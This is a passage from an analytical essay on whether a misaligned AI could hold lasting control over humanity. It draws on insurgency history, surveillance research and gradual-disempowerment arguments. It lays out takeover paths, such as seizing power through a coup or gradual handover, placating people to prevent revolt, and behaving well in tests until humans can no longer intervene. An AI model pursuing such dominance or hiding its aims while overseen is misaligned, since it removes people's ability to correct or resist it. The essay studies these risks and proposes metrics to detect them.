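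This is good evidence that the technology helps a government, but a quarter is a modest reduction. The simplest version of the estimate is only borderline statistically significant, though some versions with more controls are significant. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The police still needed people. They hired fewer officers after buying the technology, but more of the new ones worked at desks, where they could analyse its output. Deciding whether to join a protest is also a different choice from deciding whether to fire on a checkpoint.

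Protest in China has continued despite surveillance. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* logged 5,343 dissent events that year, 44 per cent more than in 2024. The count for July to September 2026 was 948, a third lower than a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026). Freedom House links the fall to heavier censorship, which hides protests from the people counting them, so the figures cannot show whether surveillance deters protest.

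Workers led 44 per cent of the events in that quarter, and many of them were demanding unpaid wages. In October, nine builders in Shantou climbed onto the roof of an apartment block to demand theirs. The authorities can settle a dispute like this by getting the builders paid, and they have much less reason to crush it than to crush a revolt. The Chinese figures show that people under heavy surveillance still protest, but not that they could overthrow the government.

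### False alarms and hidden opinions

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that surveillance of this kind can never be precise. Active opponents are rare, so even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people. In their example, a million people include ten real threats and the system is 99 per cent accurate. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 others. The police can ignore the alerts, slowly check each one by hand, or punish thousands who have done nothing. Punishing them would teach everyone that obedience does not keep them safe, a lesson that seems to have turned many peasants against Shining Path.

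Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people learn to avoid whatever signals the system looks for, and that officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. Officials can also misuse the system. In 2022, during a run on rural banks in Henan province, officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

The arithmetic of rare events depends on the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that no amount of processing power can change it. At 99.999 per cent accuracy, the same system would flag only about ten innocent people. Perhaps no system will ever predict intentions that well, since people hide them. But to take away rebels' safety in numbers, a ruler only has to recognise people who have already joined, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at identifying known individuals. An AI ruler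 might also avoid the shortage of human checkers and the dishonest officials, since these are problems of a system that people run.

An AI might still have trouble learning what people think. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially in political crises, because frightened people write less of what they believe. More data did not easily solve the problem, though material from freer countries helped. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that users also keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the censors.

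A worldwide ruler would have no free country to learn from. It could therefore misjudge its subjects as badly as US intelligence misjudged Anbar, unless it could listen to what they said in private.

The most recent test is Iran, where the government installed AI cameras in the streets after the protests of 2022 to catch women who broke the dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. The protests count against the idea that today's surveillance can prevent a mass protest, but the killings show that even a huge crowd isn't safe from men who are willing to shoot. Men can refuse to shoot, as soldiers have in other uprisings, but machines might not refuse.

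### If refusing to work changes nothing

A revolt also has to deprive the ruler of something it needs. When villages turned against Shining Path, it lost food, recruits and safe roads. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work, taxes and military service. They point to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on citizens' taxes and so can give less weight to what citizens want. If AI did most of the work everywhere, many more states would be in this position. The parallel is incomplete, since oil states still need human police and soldiers, but AI might replace them too.

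This can happen without any AI planning it. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, governments fear falling behind their rivals, and each change looks useful at the time. As in MIRI's forecast, people could lose their leverage before any AI had treated them badly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once loyal AI systems do every essential task, people can no longer harm the institution that rules them by refusing to act, and would have to attack it instead.

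*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. The objection is fair, because if progress stopped while machines still needed human repair crews, the crews would keep their leverage for as long as the halt lasted. But the scenario only requires progress to continue until machines can maintain themselves.

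### No one left to ask for help

The Sheitat fought the Islamic State alone in 2014 and lost. Tribesmen in the same province changed sides successfully in 2026, when a friendly army was nearby. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no army outside its control.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list what has brought down past governments. Foreign armies ended Hitler's Reich after twelve years, though he meant it to last a thousand. Leaders also grow old and die, new technologies favour new values, and supporters rebel. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. An AI that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies, no ageing leader and no happier neighbours. They conclude that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could probably keep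 it for millions of years. One of their doubts is cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage where power is so centralised.

They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume the institution is already dominant. A misaligned AI would first have to become dominant while states, companies and other AIs could still oppose it. Until its control was complete, people under it might still find a patron, as Ramadi's sheikhs did.

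Opposition might also last longer than the lock-in argument implies. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because autonomous AI agents can act across borders and break the law, and because AI will leave more citizens redundant and disaffected. The paper is about states run by people, but an AI ruler could also face agents it did not control. Redundant citizens would threaten it less, because they could no longer go on strike.

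How much time people had to resist would depend on how the AI gained power. If it had to conquer territory, they would have warning and probably allies. An AI that took over from the leader of a coup, or that people had gradually put in charge of the economy, might be almost dominant before anyone thought of it as an enemy.

### A ruler that gives no cause for revolt

A patient AI could avoid revolt by treating people well. In the household example, reducing the grievance from 20 to 5 raises the number of companions needed from five to 20, without any extra surveillance. People with no grievance would have no reason to join. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future like this, which they call "relative disempowerment". In it, people are better off, there is less crime and corruption, and public services work well, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions that matter.

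Such control might still be harmful, even if a ruler with contented subjects is not preying on them. Someone who cares only about how pleasant people's lives are may see nothing wrong with it, but Kulveit and colleagues write that people would have lost the ability to direct the economy towards ends they chose, even if living standards never fell. They also expect AI to shape culture, including what people want. Contentment would therefore be weak evidence that people had lost nothing important, because the AI might have helped to produce it.

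Control that people could not break would also be dangerous in practice, even while it was pleasant. Villagers in Ayacucho who had welcomed Shining Path's order could still fight the party when it turned on them, but people with no means of resisting an AI could only hope that its aims never conflicted with their needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe one such conflict, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. An AI that had treated people well only to prevent a revolt would have no reason to help them once a revolt was impossible.

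### Where the two cases part

The arguments for fragile and for lasting control share the premise that people have some power over an AI that needs them and much less over one that does not. They differ on whether an AI would give people cause to revolt while it still needs them, whether several AIs would remain strong enough to check one another, and whether an AI could run its surveillance and weapons without people.

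| Condition in Iraq and Peru | Would favour fragile control | Would favour lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Local agents abused people for private ends | Copies of an AI make the same serious mistake in many places, or come to have different aims | Large groups of AI agents keep the same aims through years of varied work |
| Armed groups could punish only some rebels | Mass protests keep succeeding under heavy AI surveillance | Governments stop mass protests with few human police or soldiers |
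| Armed groups needed people's work | Power stations and chip plants still need large crews long after AI has taken over office work | Robots run and repair these plants by themselves |
| Rebels could find a patron | Several states and companies keep AI of similar strength | One AI system gets far ahead, or rivals agree not to interfere with each other |
| Armed groups preyed on people they still needed | Misaligned AIs in tests grab resources even when people can still stop them | Misaligned AIs in tests behave well until people can no longer stop them |

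Some of this can be measured now. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of economic output that AI produces and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, which would show whether people were losing their leverage. The last row is the hardest to observe outside a test, because a friendly AI and a patient, misaligned one would behave the same way for as long as they depended on people. Good behaviour during that time would be weak evidence of what an AI would do later, just as a villager's obedience was weak evidence of loyalty to Shining Path.
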